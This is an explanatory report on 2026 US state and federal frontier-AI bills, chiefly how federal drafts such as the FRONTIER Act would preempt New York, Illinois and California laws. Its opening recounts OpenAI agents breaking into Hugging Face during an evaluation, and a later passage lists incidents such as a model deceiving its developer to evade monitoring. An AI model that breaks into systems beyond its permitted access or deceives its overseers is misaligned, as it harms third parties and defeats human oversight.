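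California's lawsuit of November 16 makes the broader allegation that a July attack by OpenAI agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The allegation resembles a negligence claim, which depends on whether a company took reasonable precautions against a danger it should have expected. If California wins, a judge will have assessed a frontier developer's safeguards without any statute that bans unsafe releases. But that assessment would come after the harm, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer to make it beforehand.

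A ban on deployment would not necessarily have covered the break-in, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed both exempted evaluation from their bans. Illinois's HB 4705 barred developers from using or deploying a dangerously risky model, but it exempted evaluation only from the ban on deployment. Illinois could therefore have argued that running a dangerous test counted as use, but it would also have had to show an unreasonable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage.

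Choosing California's text also narrowed when developers must report losing control of a model. HB 4705 and Utah's bill would have required a report if the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 315 requires one only if someone dies or is injured, or if the incident also fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions before the break-in, and their next ones begin in early 2027. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

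## Preemption in the federal bills of 2026

When 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for an AI framework in September 2026, members had already been circulating drafts for six months. The early drafts would have overridden state laws on frontier models, but by December the leading ones would leave stricter state laws in force. None of these bills had become law as of early December 2026.

### The White House framework and the June draft

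On March 20 the White House sent Congress recommendations that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The phrase echoes Executive Order 14365, which had asked for such a proposal. The recommendations had no legal force. Broadband Breakfast also reports that the privacy group EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

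That month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would have overridden at least some state AI laws and preserved some state powers over consumer protection. In July 2025 she had abandoned the moratorium because she wanted Congress to pass protections before preempting the states, whereas her draft would have done both at once.

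The first bipartisan draft came out on June 4. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a federal bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred certain state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

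Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and undergo outside audits. The Commerce Secretary could have set minimum quality standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The draft would have preempted states' own versions of these duties for three years, but the federal duties would still have covered their residents.

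Readers disagreed about whether the clause would preempt laws that states had already passed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt the three state laws on frontier developers, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that existing laws would survive. The next bill raised the same uncertainty.

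Preemption drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling", in a statement that ArcaMax reprinted from Roll Call. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed preemption.

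On June 16 more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to demand that the sponsors remove it. The signers included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some Massachusetts legislators feared for their consumer protection and data privacy laws, which have little to do with frontier models. Democrat Ted Lieu and the other chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

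In an assessment for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier model part of their draft as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists four cosponsors for the bill, two from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

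- Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model, including any catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. It would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish and follow a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department.
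- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The verification organization would have a harder job than the auditor in Illinois, who checks only whether a company kept its promises. The organization would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. It would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it had responded or intended to respond, but the bill sets no separate penalty for declining to make a correction.

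The developer in the bioweapons example earns $2 billion a year, or $6 billion over three years at a constant rate, so it would count as very large if it had spent at least $10 billion on AI in that time. When its model fails the test, it would have to publish the result, but it could still release the model unless it had promised not to in its framework.

If the framework did include a promise to withhold a failing model, the U.S. attorney general could seek an injunction as well as penalties, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive federal incident reports. Governor Hochul's rewrite had removed the New York attorney general's power to seek an injunction. By opting in, the attorney general would regain that power, but only to enforce federal duties.

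The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a release after finding a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating either order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

This emergency power resembles a deployment prohibition, but it depends on an official acting in time. New York's original rule required the developer to hold back the model whether or not the government had noticed the danger, and it also applied to unreasonable risks that were not imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the federal bill leaves the decision to release dangerous models with their developers.

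### Three subjects closed to the states

Section 9(b) bars a state from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas.

**Risk transparency** covers what a developer discloses about how it manages catastrophic risk, its test results, and the characteristics of its models where relevant to that risk.

**Outside auditing and verification** covers assessments of a developer's work on catastrophic risk, or of its compliance with rules about that risk, by anyone other than the developer. The definition also mentions any requirement to obtain "registration" or "other approval" as a condition of releasing a model.

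**Incident reporting** covers reports to government about thefts of model weights, loss of control, failed safeguards and similar events.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the section "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". That makes it narrower than the June clause on model development, and far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. But it is broader in duration, because it drops the three-year limit and would make the preemption permanent.

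Four savings clauses protect other state laws. A state could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so the October 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI under deceptive-practices laws could probably continue. It could also regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems, protect minors from harms caused by AI, and set rules for its own agencies' use of AI. If Utah had passed HB 286, this bill would probably have preserved the Utah law's child protection plans but put its public safety plans at risk.

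The bill does not define "new", and its effect on existing state laws depends heavily on that word. If "new" means enacted after the federal law, the California, New York and Illinois laws would stay in force, but other states could no longer copy them. If it means going beyond the federal duties, a state could keep the parts of its law that duplicate the federal act but not the stricter parts. The words "adopt or enforce" fit the second reading slightly better, since a clause aimed only at future laws would have little need to mention enforcement. The sponsors' wish for a national framework also supports that reading, but a court could reasonably choose either.

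ARI also worried about the drafting because the restriction applies to developers of any AI model, although the headings refer to frontier AI. The clause on incident reports mentions "safety or security incidents" without requiring a link to catastrophe. A developer of medical software might therefore argue that a state could no longer require it to report errors that injured patients. The headings and the bill's evident purpose weigh against that argument, but a clearer definition would rule it out.

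### A ban, a filing and an audit under section 9(b)

Suppose Congress had passed the July bill, and New York then reenacted its original ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would count as new, but on a plain reading it would fall outside all three subject areas, because it would not require the developer to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident. The New York legislature's original bill also required developers to publish a safety protocol, and that requirement would fall within the first area.

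A developer trying to release the failed model would have three arguments against the ban.

The savings clause on AI users lets states regulate use only if "no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" regarding a model's development, training, evaluation or release. This suggests that the drafters wanted to keep states from regulating release decisions. But the condition limits only what that clause protects, and a state law that section 9(b) doesn't cover doesn't need the clause's protection.

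It could also stretch the auditing definition to cover enforcement. When New York's attorney general examines whether a release was lawful, someone other than the developer is assessing compliance with a rule about catastrophic risk. But on that reading, every state rule on catastrophic risk would become an audit rule as soon as anyone enforced it, and the bill's other two categories would be unnecessary.

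The argument from implied conflict is more serious. Congress would have let the Commerce Secretary stop a release only when catastrophe was imminent and, in most cases, only after giving the developer notice and a chance to respond. A state that stopped releases at a lower level of risk, without those steps, might upset the balance Congress had struck. New York could answer that Congress listed three subjects and left this one out, and that section 8 makes emergency orders the exclusive method for federal officials and does not mention the states. New York's answer seems better, but the bill does not settle the matter, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would sue.

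New York's filing requirement under section 1428 would probably be more vulnerable to preemption, because the auditing definition expressly mentions registration as a condition of release. The federal bill also has its own, almost identically worded requirement that a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file.

New York could still argue that its filing falls outside the definition, which covers requirements that relate to reducing catastrophic risk. A list of contacts and owners has little to do with that. The word "obtains" also suggests an approval that someone grants, whereas a developer in New York simply files. A court might accept these distinctions, but it would have to explain why Congress named registration if it didn't mean a filing like this one.

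The Illinois audit clearly falls within the second area. It requires an outsider to check a developer's compliance with rules about catastrophic risk, which is nearly how the federal act defines that area. Illinois could keep the audit only by persuading a court that a law passed before the federal act is not "new", or that its audit adds nothing to the federal one.

The July bill would therefore have tended to preempt milder state laws and spare more severe ones. A state could probably have banned unsafe releases outright, but it could not have required an outside expert to approve each release, or perhaps even required developers to register. This gave legislators who wanted their laws to survive a reason to prefer prohibitions to the disclosure rules that states had been copying from California. The bill came too late to influence the three existing state laws, since even the latest, Illinois's,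 was enacted more than two weeks before the bill was introduced.

ARI also complained that preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop. That criticism of the verification system is fair, because very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department licensed one with room for new clients. The gap would be shorter for the duties that states already impose. The federal framework, compliance audit and filing requirements would each take effect within a year for existing large developers, with no delay for transparency reports. But if section 9(b) covered existing laws, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one applied.

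### Trahan's floor, and who would measure it

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws that are "more protective" than the federal act. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

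The floor would resolve the doubt about New York's original ban, at least if its words have their ordinary meaning. A state that forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk protects its residents more than a federal law that allows the release until catastrophe is imminent. The table compares the outcomes, using the duties in the July text as the federal standard.

| State rule | Under the July text | Under a floor set at the July duties |
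|---|---|---|
| New York's original deployment prohibition | Probably survives, unless a court finds an implied conflict | Survives |
| New York's filing requirement | Probably barred | Probably displaced, since the federal filing is yearly and carries ten times the daily penalty |
| Illinois compliance audit | Barred, unless "new" spares existing laws | Duplicates the federal audit for most developers |
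| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Barred, unless "new" spares existing laws | Displaced by the federal 72 hours |
| California's whistleblower protections | Outside the three areas | Unaffected, because the July bill has no equivalent |
| General laws against deceptive marketing | Saved | Saved |

A federal floor could strengthen state rules in places. The July bill treats the theft of a model's weights as an incident in itself, while all three states count it as one only once someone has been hurt. Developers everywhere would have to report such a theft within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened.

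Other comparisons are harder. The Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, whatever they spend on AI. The federal audit requirement applies only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on AI over three years. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over that period would need an audit under Illinois law but not under federal law, so Illinois law is more protective in that case. The federal act is more protective when the developer is very large, because a licensed verifier would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws, single provisions, or the effect on each company.

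Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is weaker than the federal one, but reports no answer from the summary. Without a special rule, judges would decide. A state would sue under its own law, the developer would argue that the law was void because it was weaker than the federal one, and a court would compare the two, perhaps years after the model's release. Different courts could reach different answers about the same kind of provision.

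Congress could assign the decision to an agency instead. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether a state law gives greater protection than the Act. An agency could tell developers which state laws still applied before they released anything. But the July bill gives most of its rulemaking to the Commerce Department, which Executive Order 14365 directed to identify "onerous" state AI laws. An administration that disliked state regulation could use such a role to find that few state laws were more protective.

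Developers could also dispute what "protective" means. A model that finds software flaws can help hospitals fix them or criminals exploit them. The July bill weighs a model's benefits against its risks, so a developer could argue that a state ban that ignores the benefits is stricter but not more protective. If Congress wants states to be able to prohibit any release that federal law allows, it could prevent most of these disputes by saying so in the bill.

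### Bills that would put release decisions in Washington

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators, first reported by Reuters. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Residents would have lost any state ban but gained a federal substitute, which the June and July texts offered only in emergencies or not at all.

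Around the start of December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with Trahan's revision and finds that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which it calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

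| Federal text | Effect on state frontier laws | Main federal control |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Bars laws on model development for three years | Published plans, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Permanently bars new duties in three areas | Disclosure, audits and emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care and power to block models |
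| FRONTIER Act revision, November | Leaves stronger laws standing | Outside verification and power to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Leaves stronger laws standing | Government testing, binding standards and power to block models |
| MONITOR Act, December | Leaves stronger laws standing | Approval before release |

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer in the example would need federal approval to release its model, and a failed bioweapons test would presumably make approval hard to get. Independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the company to test the model before any deployment, internal or external. The Commerce Secretary could block the release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous.

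Either system would make a state prohibition less necessary, but a prohibition could still matter when state and federal officials disagreed. Suppose federal officials approved a model under the MONITOR Act and New York then banned it. The two laws would not strictly contradict each other, because the federal approval would allow the developer to release the model without requiring it to. Yet the developer could argue that New York was obstructing a decision Congress had entrusted to federal experts. Earlier cases on impossibility show that a state cannot always defend its law by saying the company was free not to sell. A bill that preserves stronger state laws would defeat the obstruction argument most reliably if it expressly allowed states to ban models that federal officials had approved.

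State laws would also matter during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Well before the election, Axios predicted that if they won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main vehicle for legislation. Trahan announced her floor about two weeks after the election. The timing suggests that she no longer needed to offer a ceiling to win Republican support, though the criticism since June had already given her enough reason to change it.

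In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choice between the election and the start of the new Congress. The possible bills were the July version of the FRONTIER Act and one that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, though a deal seemed far off. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

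The election makes a federal ceiling harder to pass, and a floor is still difficult. A House bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Of the three December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. If the two sides keep blocking each other, state laws will stay in force.

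The administration's position has also shifted. In February the White House condemned Utah's disclosure bill as unfixable. By December its new Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalize what the administration already does. This makes it harder for federal officials to argue that audits and checks before release are too burdensome in principle, though they can still argue that only the federal government should impose them.

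Industry groups still make that case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and the group counted 131 enacted in 2025. The three frontier laws apply to a handful of companies and require much the same documents, so they can account for very little of the total.

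The argument for a single rule is stronger for releases, because one large state's ban could hold up a model everywhere. Federal officials can draw on classified information about weapons, which state officials mostly cannot, and they can stop a release everywhere at once. If two states judged the same test results differently, a developer might delay a safe model nationwide, or release a dangerous one from a state that allowed it. A federal floor would not remove that problem, so companies that want uniformity may see little benefit in Trahan's revision.

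That argument depends on the federal government having and using the power to stop a dangerous release. The June draft offered mainly disclosure and audits, and the July bill added only emergency orders. If either had become the ceiling, a state that wanted earlier action might have had to rely on a Commerce Secretary who disagreed. Carson defends state legislators as a backstop that has acted on technology while Congress stalled, and Congress's record on AI since 2024 supports him. The case for state authority would be weaker if there were a federal licensing system with a good record, but no law has created one. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027, so developers will have begun complying with them before the new House can vote on a replacement.
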